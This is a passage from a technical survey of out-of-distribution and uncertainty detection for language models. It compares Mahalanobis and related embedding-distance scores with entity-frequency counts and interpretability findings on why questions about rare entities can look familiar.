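3. Average the vectors over the tokens, a step called *pooling*, so that each input has a single embedding.
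4. Fit a distribution to these embeddings, usually by calculating their mean and how they vary around it.
5. Calculate the embedding of a new input in the same way and measure its distance from the distribution.
6. Flag the input if the distance is above a threshold.

A developer can set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, for example at the distance that 95% of them fall below. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of familiar inputs, and the share of unusual inputs it catches depends on the method. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested a detector for image classifiers at this setting. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the method caught 90.9% of the images from a collection of scenes, compared with 45.6% for the best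 earlier method.

The choice of layer also matters. Detectors for models with a separate encoder and decoder usually use embeddings from the last layer of each. The middle layers may work better for models that only write text from left to right, which include most current chatbots, according to evidence cited in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025).

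Averaging the token vectors can hide unusual tokens, because vectors that differ from the mean in opposite directions cancel out. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore measure a distance for each token and average the distances instead.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score would be the ordinary straight-line distance from the mean of the reference set. But embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be normal in one direction and extreme in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

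MD(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

*x* is the embedding of the new input, a column of *d* numbers, and μ is the mean of the reference embeddings. The difference *x* − μ is how far the input is from the mean in each dimension, and ᵀ turns this column into a row so that the product is a single number. Σ is the *covariance matrix*, a *d*-by-*d* table. Its diagonal contains the variance of each dimension, and its other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which the reference set varies a lot. The formula gives the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but leaving out the square root does not change the order of the scores.

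Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, which vary independently. The reference set has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first dimension and a variance of 0.25 in the second. For the points (3, 0) and (0, 1.5), the formula gives

MD(3, 0) = 3²/4 = 2.25 and MD(0, 1.5) = 1.5²/0.25 = 9.

The point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5) in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis score is a quarter as large. It is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is not unusual, while (0, 1.5) is three standard deviations away.

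Computing this score is equivalent to fitting a *Gaussian* (a multidimensional bell curve) to the reference embeddings and measuring how improbable the new embedding is under it. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measured the distance to the closest class. A model that writes text has no such classes, so detectors for language models usually fit a single Gaussian to the whole reference set.

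A small reference set makes the covariance matrix Σ hard to estimate. Mistral 7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but 1,000 examples can vary around their mean in at most 999 independent directions. Σ then has no inverse, so the calculation needs an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to each variance or reducing the number of dimensions.

### Relative, robust and nearest-neighbour distances

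Text can be far from a reference set for reasons that have little to do with its domain. *Relative Mahalanobis distance* tries to remove these by subtracting the distance to a broad background corpus:

RMD(*x*) = MD(*x*) − MD₀(*x*).

MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the background embeddings. Suppose the background in the example above has the same mean, (0, 0), but variances of 4 and 9. The point (3, 0) then scores 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, because the reference set and the background vary equally in that direction. The point (0, 1.5) scores 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, because it is unusual for the reference set but common in the background. A positive score suggests that an input fits the background better than the reference set, and a negative one suggests the opposite. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced this score for classifiers, to catch inputs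 that differ only slightly from familiar ones. The score raised AUROC by up to 15% on a test with genomic sequences.

*Robust density estimation* also uses the Mahalanobis formula, but it first compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions with kernel principal component analysis. It estimates the covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the reference set, so that a few odd examples do not make the distribution look wider than it is. Yoo and Jang (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, designed it to detect word changes that attackers make to fool a text classifier. The method had the highest score in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

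Both methods still assume that the reference embeddings form one roughly bell-shaped cloud. Suppose half of a reference set lies close to (3, 1) and half close to (−3, 1). A new input at (0, 1) is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although no reference example is near it.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this problem because it does not fit a distribution. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every embedding to length 1, sorts the reference embeddings by their distance from the new one, and uses the distance to the *k*th closest as the score. In the example, the rescaled input is about 1.17 from both groups, out of a maximum of 2. The disadvantage is that the method must store all the reference embeddings and needs a chosen value for *k*.

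### Summarisation and translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues at Google showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) that these methods could work well for models that write text. They used the summarisation model PEGASUS, which they had trained further on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. They fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 XSum examples and a background Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4. They then tried to distinguish BBC articles from news by other publishers and from online stories and conversations.

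The AUROC values below measure how well each score separates the unfamiliar collection from BBC articles, not bad summaries from good ones. *Input* distances use the article's embedding, and *output* distances use the generated summary's. *Perplexity*, the usual alternative, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own summary.

| Unfamiliar collection | Input MD | Input RMD | Input nearest neighbour | Output RMD | Perplexity |
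|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.424 |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.743 | 0.962 | 0.665 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| Forum conversations | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 0.800 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.851 |

All the distances separated conversations and stories from BBC news almost perfectly. Subtracting the background mattered most for news from other publishers, where the plain Mahalanobis distance of the input was much weaker. The perplexity result for CNN/DailyMail is below 0.5, so the model was usually more confident about its summaries of these articles than about those of BBC articles. For several CNN/DailyMail articles, including one about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, the model's whole summary was the useless sentence "All images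 are copyrighted".

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller model on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a standard collection, and used 100,000 pairs each for the reference set and the background. The input RMD had an AUROC of 0.957 for passages from the Koran, 0.959 for computing texts and 0.969 for film subtitles, but only 0.389 for legal texts. The detector therefore tended to rate legal texts as more familiar than the kind of data the model was trained on. The legal texts shared many words and phrases with the training data, which may explain the result. Failing to flag them did no harm, because the model translated them better than any other collection in the test, according to an automatic quality score.

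### An unfamiliar domain and a missing fact

An input can be unfamiliar without being difficult. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls a change of domain or style that leaves the task the same a *background shift*. In one test, a perplexity-based detector trained on film reviews distinguished them from reviews of local businesses with an AUROC of 0.987. But a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones was 94.4% accurate on the business reviews, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews. For two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC was similar, at 0.946, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. Like perplexity, embedding distance can detect a new domain without showing whether the model will do worse in it.

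*Semantic shift* is a change in the features that determine the answer. For example, a flight-booking system might receive a request for a meal voucher, which fits none of the categories the system was trained to recognise.

A model can lack a fact even when the question involves neither kind of shift. For example, it may know where Dante was born but not where a minor poet was born. The two questions have the same subject matter, style and wording, and both ask for a town. They differ only in the name, and the next section examines how much a rare name changes the embedding.

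A large embedding distance indicates a lack of similar inputs in the reference set. Researchers often describe this distance as a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge or training data. But it can miss rare facts, because a model can have seen thousands of similar questions without seeing the answer to this one. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of uncertainty scores, notes that methods based on embedding distance also cannot identify ambiguous inputs within a familiar domain.

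Ren and colleagues' results suggest that distance may be a poor guide to quality within one domain. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections and compared the ratings with the scores using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A tau of 0 means no relation. Across all four collections, the tau for input RMD was 0.336. Among the BBC summaries alone, it was 0.015, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. With 100 summaries, chance typically moves tau by about 0.07, so these data show no relation between input RMD and quality within the familiar domain, though they cannot exclude a weak one.

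The overall correlation probably arose because the model wrote worse summaries for the less familiar collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries had an average rating of 0.70 for BBC news and 0.38 for chat dialogues. A score that only identified the source of each text would therefore correlate with quality. Such a score can still be useful for deciding which summaries to withhold. When Ren and colleagues combined output RMD with perplexity for this purpose, tau was 0.415 across the four collections, compared with 0.385 and 0.300 for the two scores separately.

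### What the reference set represents

Papers on these detectors often describe the score as the distance from a model's training data. This fits Ren and colleagues' translation model, since they trained it on WMT15 and took the reference set from the same collection. It rarely fits a general-purpose language model, because most of the training data is the pretraining corpus and the reference set is almost never a sample of it.

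Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, reserved 1,000 examples from each dataset's training portion for methods that need a reference set. For TriviaQA, "distance from the training data" therefore means distance from 1,000 trivia questions, which the model may never have seen in that form. These questions average about 19 tokens each, or about 19,000 in total, while the OLMo 2 corpus has about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 200 million times as many.

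These two distances can differ greatly. A request to fix a computer program is far from a set of trivia questions, but a pretraining corpus usually contains a lot of code. A trivia question about a person the corpus never mentions may be close to the reference set because it resembles other trivia questions. The developer's choice of reference questions affects the score but not an entity's frequency in the corpus.

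Relative distance does not solve this problem. It subtracts an input's distance to a background set, which usually comes from web text that resembles a pretraining corpus. Being close to that text raises the score, so an input can look riskier because it resembles most of the model's pretraining data.

Vazhentsev and colleagues build the reference set from the model's own answers to a set of training questions, keeping only the answers that pass a test of correctness. The score then measures how far a new answer is from answers that the model got right. They explain that researchers do not use the pretraining corpus as the reference set because it is extremely large and usually not public. A model may also perform badly on parts of the corpus, so being close to pretraining text would not guarantee a good answer. However, using the model's correct answers requires questions with known answers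 or some other way of grading them.

### Distances on the question and on the answer

A detector can measure the embedding of the question, the answer or both. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) distinguishes scores that depend only on the query from those that also depend on a particular answer.

A system can calculate a question-side distance before the model writes anything, and use it to decline the question or look up a document first. Because this distance doesn't depend on the answer, it gives the same risk score whether the model answers Florence or Ravenna. It can at best estimate how likely the model is to get that kind of question wrong.

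An answer-side distance can differ between the two answers, but the system has to generate an answer before it can calculate the score. The distance also partly reflects the question, because the hidden states of the answer tokens contain information from earlier tokens.

Ren and colleagues found that output distances worked better for summarisation and input distances for translation. They suggest that bad summaries, which may be repetitive or unrelated to the article, look very different from good ones. In the chat dialogues, the plain output distance had a tau of 0.352 with human ratings, compared with 0.133 for the input distance, so it also helped to identify bad summaries within a single unfamiliar collection.

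This contrast was probably increased by how they built the output score. They fitted the reference Gaussian to summaries written by people and the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of C4 documents. Many of the model's summaries were likely poor, so the score could respond to signs of failed generation as well as to a change of subject. A wrong answer to a factual question may show no such signs. For example, naming Ravenna as an Italian poet's birthplace is as fluent and plausible as naming Florence.

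## Why do questions about rare entities look familiar in embedding space?

A detector based on embedding distance may score "In which Italian city was Dante Alighieri born?" and the same question about a minor poet as equally familiar, even if the model can answer only the one about Dante.

None of the studies in this section measured embedding distance separately for questions about popular and obscure entities. They measured related things, such as the vectors of single words and names, so each explanation below is partly inference. Some of their results are also evidence against the idea that rare entities look familiar, because a model's hidden states often differ between names it can recall facts about and names it cannot.

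### The name as a share of the question

Suppose the minor poet is named Renzo Maltori, an invented name, and the tokenizer splits his name and Dante Alighieri's into three tokens each. Both questions then have ten tokens, including the question mark, and share seven of them.

The starting vectors of the tokens do not contain context. When a detector averages them, the seven shared tokens contribute the same amount to both questions' averages, so these averages differ by only 3/10 of the difference between the names' average vectors. If the names' average vectors are 10 units apart, the questions' averages are 3 units apart.

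This dilution alone does not make a rare name look familiar by Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to the spread of the reference set. Averaging also shrinks the spread that comes from differences among the reference names. Suppose that, along one direction, the names in the reference questions have a standard deviation of 1 and Maltori's name lies 3 from their mean. If all the questions had the same wording apart from the name, averaging would multiply both numbers by 0.3. Maltori's question would lie 0.9 from the mean, which is still three standard deviations.

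A question with a rare name doesn't stand out, mainly because real reference questions vary so much in wording and topic. Suppose the average of the other seven tokens also has a standard deviation of 1 in this direction, independently of the names. Whole-question averages then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.76. If the rest of Maltori's question is typical, it lies only 0.9/0.76 = 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. In a question of 19 tokens, the average length in TriviaQA, the same name would put it only 0.55 standard deviations away.

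Hidden states in later layers, however, also depend on context. In a left-to-right model, that context includes only earlier tokens, so the five tokens before the name have identical vectors in both questions at every layer. The word "born" and the question mark follow the name, so their vectors can change with it. Up to five of the ten vectors can therefore differ.

Some detectors use only the last token's vector, which avoids averaging. By that point the model has processed the whole question, so the vector can contain a lot of information about the name. But the model also uses this vector to predict what comes next, which for both questions is probably the name of an Italian city. Only measurements can show how much of the vector depends on the poet.

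Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They took about 160,000 sentences that mention roughly 7,800 entities and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each mention. They gave the model each sentence twice and used the second copy, so that the vector could reflect the words after the name as well as those before it. They then scored how well each entity's vectors formed a separate cluster, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

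When Sakata and colleagues compressed the vectors of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters from 4,096 dimensions to 20, the score was 0.90, only 3% lower than with all the dimensions. A Mahalanobis distance gives all directions equal weight after scaling them, so 20 of them would contribute about 0.5% of a typical distance score. This supports the view that an entity's identity is a small part of what the distance measures. However, they chose the 20 dimensions to separate the entities as well as possible, and a name may affect many of the others too.

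The clusters in this model also varied by layer. They were clearest at around the sixth to eighth of its 32 layers and less distinct later on. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by the eighth layer. A detector that uses the last layer may therefore rely on vectors that have lost some information about which entity is meant. It is unknown whether this is equally true of rare entities, because the study left out entities with fewer than five mentions and did not divide the rest by popularity.

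### What word pieces reveal about an unknown name

A tokenizer is unlikely to have a single token for a surname as rare as Maltori, so it splits the name into pieces such as "Malt" and "ori". These pieces appear in many other names and words in the training data. They suggest an Italian surname, and the first name "Renzo" suggests a man. The hidden states for Maltori could therefore resemble those for thousands of familiar Italian men, even if the training data never mentions him.

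The best evidence for this concerns ordinary nouns and verbs. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on words that are rare in their training text. It used eight model designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. A large language model wrote a correct sentence for each of two equally rare words, such as "captivation" and "spectrography", and a program swapped the words to make two wrong sentences. A small model passed if it gave the correct sentences a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

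Accuracy on this test of meaning was about 30 percentage points lower for words seen only once than for the most frequent words, but it was still significantly above 50%. To explain this, Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model may infer a rare word's rough meaning from its pieces, or may learn something useful from a single occurrence.

They also trained models that had a separate token for every word instead of pieces. With the 100-million-word corpus, the whole-word model fell to chance on words seen once, but the models that used pieces did not. With the smaller corpus, even the whole-word model stayed above chance. A model can evidently learn something from a single occurrence, but what it learns seems to disappear as it trains on more text. A modern pretraining corpus is tens of thousands of times larger than the 100-million-word corpus, so a model probably relies on pieces for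 most names it has seen once. But modern models may retain more, because they have far more capacity than these models, which had around 125 million parameters.

The pieces help with some tasks more than others. In a test of whether nouns agreed with their verbs, pronouns or determiners, accuracy was only 8 to 13 points lower for the least frequent words than for the most frequent. A piece such as "-s" marks a plural whatever the noun means. The pieces of a surname may similarly show that it belongs to an Italian without revealing where he was born. If so, a rare name would look like a normal name in a normal question, and distance from other questions measures only that resemblance.

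The subword pieces of a rare word sometimes reveal very little about its meaning. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2020) had BERT complete sentences about common and uncommon things. For "A lime is a", its most probable words were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but for "A kumquat is a" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". BERT is old and small, but the example shows that a model can treat a rare word as grammatically ordinary while getting its meaning badly wrong.

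The hidden state of a rare name may also contain less information specific to that name. According to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), a model can write out the full name of a frequent entity from a single vector, the middle-layer hidden state of the name's last token. For less common entities, this vector does not contain the whole name, although the model can still copy the name from the surrounding text. A detector that reads the last token's hidden state may therefore get a fairly generic vector when the name is rare.

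### Known and unknown facts about the same person

Answering a factual question requires linking two entities, but the question usually names only one of them. Suppose a model answers correctly when asked where Dante was born but not when asked where he married. The two questions have the same subject and differ in little more than the verb. An embedding distance could separate them based on the difference between being born and marrying, but that difference is much the same for every other person, including those whose place of marriage the model gets right.

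This argument leaves out the information that a model retrieves from its parameters, which hidden states contain along with the wording and topic. Hidden states might therefore differ when the model has nothing to retrieve. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12,293 questions made from Wikidata triples.

They divided two models' wrong answers into two kinds by blocking some of the models' *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. For each answer, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In these cases the model has relied on something it learned about the subject, as when it wrongly says Dante died in Florence. They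 called the remaining errors *unassociated*.

The hidden states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed more distinct groups. In Llama 3 8B, detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) but did little better than chance on associated errors (0.48 to 0.69).

The table shows how often each result occurred for the subjects with the fewest and the most Wikipedia page views.

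| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up 29% of errors about the most viewed subjects but only about 1% of errors about the least viewed. The similarity between known and unknown facts about one person is therefore a good explanation for undetected errors about famous people. It explains much less about obscure people, since nearly all errors about them were of the kind with distinctive hidden states.

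The separation may reflect how famous the subjects are more than whether the answers are wrong. Only 5% of the answers about the least viewed subjects were correct, so a program that only distinguished obscure subjects from famous ones would separate many unassociated errors from correct answers. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects would show how much of the separation popularity doesn't explain. The boundary between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary. It is set at the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it too, and an unassociated error may still draw on some knowledge of the subject.

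### Marks that frequency leaves on embeddings

Researchers found that embeddings reflect word frequency well before the current generation of models. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) examined a translation model and word2vec, an early program for learning word vectors. Each word in these models has one fixed vector, like the input vectors of a modern model. The researchers classed the most frequent 20% of words as popular and the rest as rare, and found that more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare.

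This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because rare words made up 80% of the vocabulary and neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time. The meanings of the neighbours are better evidence. The words closest to "Peking" in the word2vec vectors included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. Popular words had sensible neighbours. A plot of the vectors' two main directions also showed rare and popular words in different regions.

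Gong and colleagues thought this was harmful and found a way to reduce it. They trained a second network to tell rare words from popular ones by their embeddings, while training the embeddings to make that task harder. The new embeddings did better than the originals in tests of word similarity, language modelling, text classification and translation.

Models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) took ten sentences for each of 500 words and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The radius rose with the logarithm of the word's training frequency, with a correlation of 0.63, so the vectors for a rare word tended to be closer together.

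Country names showed a similar pattern, with the spheres for African countries averaging 85% of the radius of those for North American countries, whose names presumably appear more often in BERT's English training text. Zhou and colleagues also found that cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two vectors are, tends to overestimate the similarity of words with tight clouds compared with human judgments.

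Rare words were also easier to identify. A simple classifier that had seen one example of each word misidentified 3% of the vectors for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, compared with 40% for words with more than 10 million. One likely reason is that very common words have many senses.

This limits the explanation based on common word pieces. BERT splits "intermission" and "interwoven" into "inter" and a second piece, and Zhou and colleagues used only the vector for "inter". The error rate for split words was still just 4%. BERT reads in both directions, so the vector for "inter" contained information from the rest of the word. A model that reads from left to right can combine information from all the pieces at the last one, so a name made of common pieces need not have an embedding like a common word's. But every word tested occurred at least 100 times in the training text, so these results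 do not cover the rarest words.

### Why a mark of frequency need not increase the distance

A sign of rarity helps a distance-based detector only if it moves rare entities away from the centre of the reference set, and several of these findings suggest that it may not.

In the models that Gong and colleagues studied, all the word vectors started close to the origin, and each occurrence of a word in training moved its vector. The vectors of popular words moved about twice as far on average, so those of rare words stayed closer to the origin. If the centre of the reference set is also close to the origin, a rare word will look more typical than a popular one. A word whose vectors form a tight cloud is not necessarily distant either, because the cloud's size measures how much the vector changes from sentence to sentence, not where the cloud is.

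The vectors for subjects in Llama 3 show a similar pattern. Cheang and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the vectors behind unassociated errors were about 5% shorter than those behind correct answers. The vectors behind associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that familiar embeddings have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Mahalanobis formula then gives a familiar input a score of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A vector 5% shorter than average scores 0.95² × 4,096 = 3,697, which is more than four standard deviations below the average. This is extremely unusual, but a detector that flags only large distances would rate the input as more familiar than almost everything in the reference set.

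The centre of real embeddings is usually some way from the origin, so shortening a vector can increase or decrease its distance from that centre. Cheang and colleagues measured the vectors of subjects rather than of whole questions. Their result shows that a weaker signal from the subject need not mean a greater distance from the centre, but it does not show that rare subjects lie closer to it.

A nearest-neighbour distance could also fail if the vectors of rare names resemble each other. A new rare name would then have close neighbours whenever the reference set contains other rare names, whether or not the model can answer questions about any of them.

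### Directions for known and unknown entities

The strongest evidence that a model registers whether it recognises a name comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a hidden state down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state *x* as

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

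Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* is an activation measuring how strongly that direction is present in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant vector. The autoencoder has many more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, but its training penalises both approximation errors and the number of activations above zero, so most activations are zero for any one hidden state. The few nonzero ones often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment.

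Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models about the attributes of each. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. For each direction, they calculated the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones. They looked for directions where this difference was large for all four types of entity, to rule out those specific to, say, obscure films.

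One direction activated mostly on known entities of every type, and another mostly on unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction activated on the invented player Wilson Brown, film *20 Angry Men* and song "Turquoise Submarine". These names consist of common words, so the model was responding to the combination. The direction was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

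Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. As it answered, they added a multiple of one direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that end the instruction. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

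These additions were about twice the length of the hidden state itself, so they show that the direction can cause a refusal, but not that the model normally uses it this way. Ferrando and colleagues tested that more convincingly by changing the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

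The directions also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention components normally copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. These components attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

This work defines unknown entities by the model's wrong answers rather than by frequency. It also leaves out entities the model partly knows, so it doesn't show whether activations change gradually between an entity with three mentions and one with three thousand. An obscure but real poet may look more familiar than an invented film.

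### Familiar names without the facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built a replacement for parts of the model from 30 million *features*, which play much the same role as the directions in a sparse autoencoder. They used this replacement to trace which features led to a given answer, then tested the results by changing those features in the original model.

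*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a circuit that makes the model it studies decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this circuit. Hallucinations can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact in question, as may happen with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

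This kind of feature responds to the name rather than to the link between the name and an answer, so it is least reliable for people the model has read about without learning much. It could also fail for an obscure person who shares a celebrity's name. For example, a question about a plumber called Michael Jordan may well activate the features for the basketball player.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are selected successes. They show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it misfires or whether it misfires more often for rarer entities.

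### Information that a generic distance misses

Other work confirms that a model contains information about how much it has learned about an entity. Gottesman and Geva (2024), cited by Ferrando and colleagues, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of names, and the classifiers' output correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about each entity. The program Merullo and colleagues built to estimate training counts also used signals from inside a model.

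A model's answers can also carry information about frequency. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) had two open OLMo 3 models rate the popularity of entities from 0 to 1,000 or choose the more popular of two. The judgements matched exposure in the pretraining corpus more closely than popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the models compared pairs. Asking a model directly whether it knows an entity may work less well, since Gemma 2 tended towards "yes" even for unknown entities in tests by Ferrando and colleagues.

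Training can also teach a model to act on the difference. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline the questions behind its unassociated errors while still answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of the unassociated-error questions. After the same training on associated errors, the model declined only 33% of the associated-error questions.

These methods test for a particular signal, whereas a Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose that unknown names lie three standard deviations from known ones in one direction and match them in all others. A classifier that used only this direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. With 4,096 dimensions, as in the example of the shorter vectors, the distance score of a familiar input has a standard deviation of about 90. An unknown name adds only 3² = 9 to this score on average, so the distance has an AUROC of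 0.53, barely better than guessing. Compressing the embeddings to 100 dimensions would raise it to 0.67 if the compression preserved that direction.

For entities that a model clearly does not recognise, the evidence therefore suggests that the hidden states contain the information but a generic distance uses it poorly. For a missing fact about a familiar person, the information may be largely absent, since the hidden states behind associated errors look so much like those behind correct answers. Rare but real entities fall between these two cases and are the hardest to judge. Gottesman and colleagues have annotated the entities in their models' training text, so a researcher could use those models to measure embedding distance directly at each level of frequency.

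## Does frequency predict a model's knowledge better than embedding distance?

No published study appears to have compared entity counts with hidden-state distances on the same model and questions. The indirect evidence favours frequency for questions about rare entities and distance for text from an unfamiliar domain. But in most of the relevant tests, the probability a model assigns to its own answer predicts errors better than a count or a distance does.

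### How to compare them directly

A fair comparison needs one model, one set of questions and one set of labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. It also needs an open training corpus in which researchers can count entities. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained would be a good choice, because their Wikipedia corpus already links each passage to the entities it mentions. A test with one of these models could work as follows:

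1. Ask the model the 14,000 or so questions in PopQA and mark its answers.
2. Count the training passages that mention the subject of each question, and those that mention both the subject and the model's answer.
3. Record the hidden states for the question and for the answer, and measure how far each lies from a reference set.
4. Calculate the AUROC of every count and distance on the same errors.
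5. Repeat the calculation for each relation separately, because some relations are much easier to guess than others.

Each frequency count should be compared with an embedding distance that uses the same information. Before the model answers, a detector has only the question, so the subject's frequency should be compared with the question's distance. After the model answers, the number of passages that mention both the subject and that answer should be compared with the answer's distance. The co-occurrence count that Kandpal and colleagues used doesn't fit either comparison, because it requires the correct answer. If it predicted the model's knowledge better than a distance did, part of its advantage would come from information that no detector has.

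The result could also depend on the reference set, so the test should include one set of other trivia questions and one of random passages from the corpus. Researchers would have to choose the layer using separate questions, since picking the best of many layers on the test questions would favour distance.

The comparison can also unfairly favor frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one will therefore often be right. On such questions, frequency would predict correct answers even if the model had learned nothing about area.

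Gottesman and colleagues' models answered about 7% of PopQA correctly, or roughly 1,000 questions. With that many, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 between the AUROCs of frequency and embedding distance would be clear. But results from models this weak may not hold for larger ones, so the test should also include other open models.

OLMo-2-13B is a good candidate because *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* counts entities up to each saved version of the model. A researcher could ask the same question throughout training and see whether the answer becomes correct as the count rises or as the distance falls. The wording would stay the same, so differences in difficulty between questions could not explain the result. Another useful design comes from *From Data to Knowledge*, which counts how often each test fact appears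 in a corpus and then trains several models on that corpus. With this design, the counts would be the same for every model and only the distances would differ.

Pythia and its training corpus, the Pile, are also both open. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) used them to test whether frequency makes a model's answers harder to change. It measured how much statements in the prompt altered the model's answers and counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer in the Pile. For Pythia-6.9B, answers were harder to change when the entity and answer appeared together more often, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Few answers about frequent pairs were easy to change, while answers about rare pairs varied widely, so a count alone is unlikely to identify every fact that a model has learned firmly.

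### Distances measured on generated answers

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. They used three older chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- PreciseWikiQA has short questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages.
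- NonExistentRefusal has questions about invented entities, and an answer is an error if it treats the entity as real.
- LongWiki requires long answers, which a language model checks against Wikipedia.
- RAGTruth requires summaries and other texts based on supplied material.

The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Robust density estimation was among the five worst in 7 of them. The table shows the average AUROCs of these methods and three simpler scores.

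| Score | PreciseWikiQA | NonExistentRefusal | LongWiki | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
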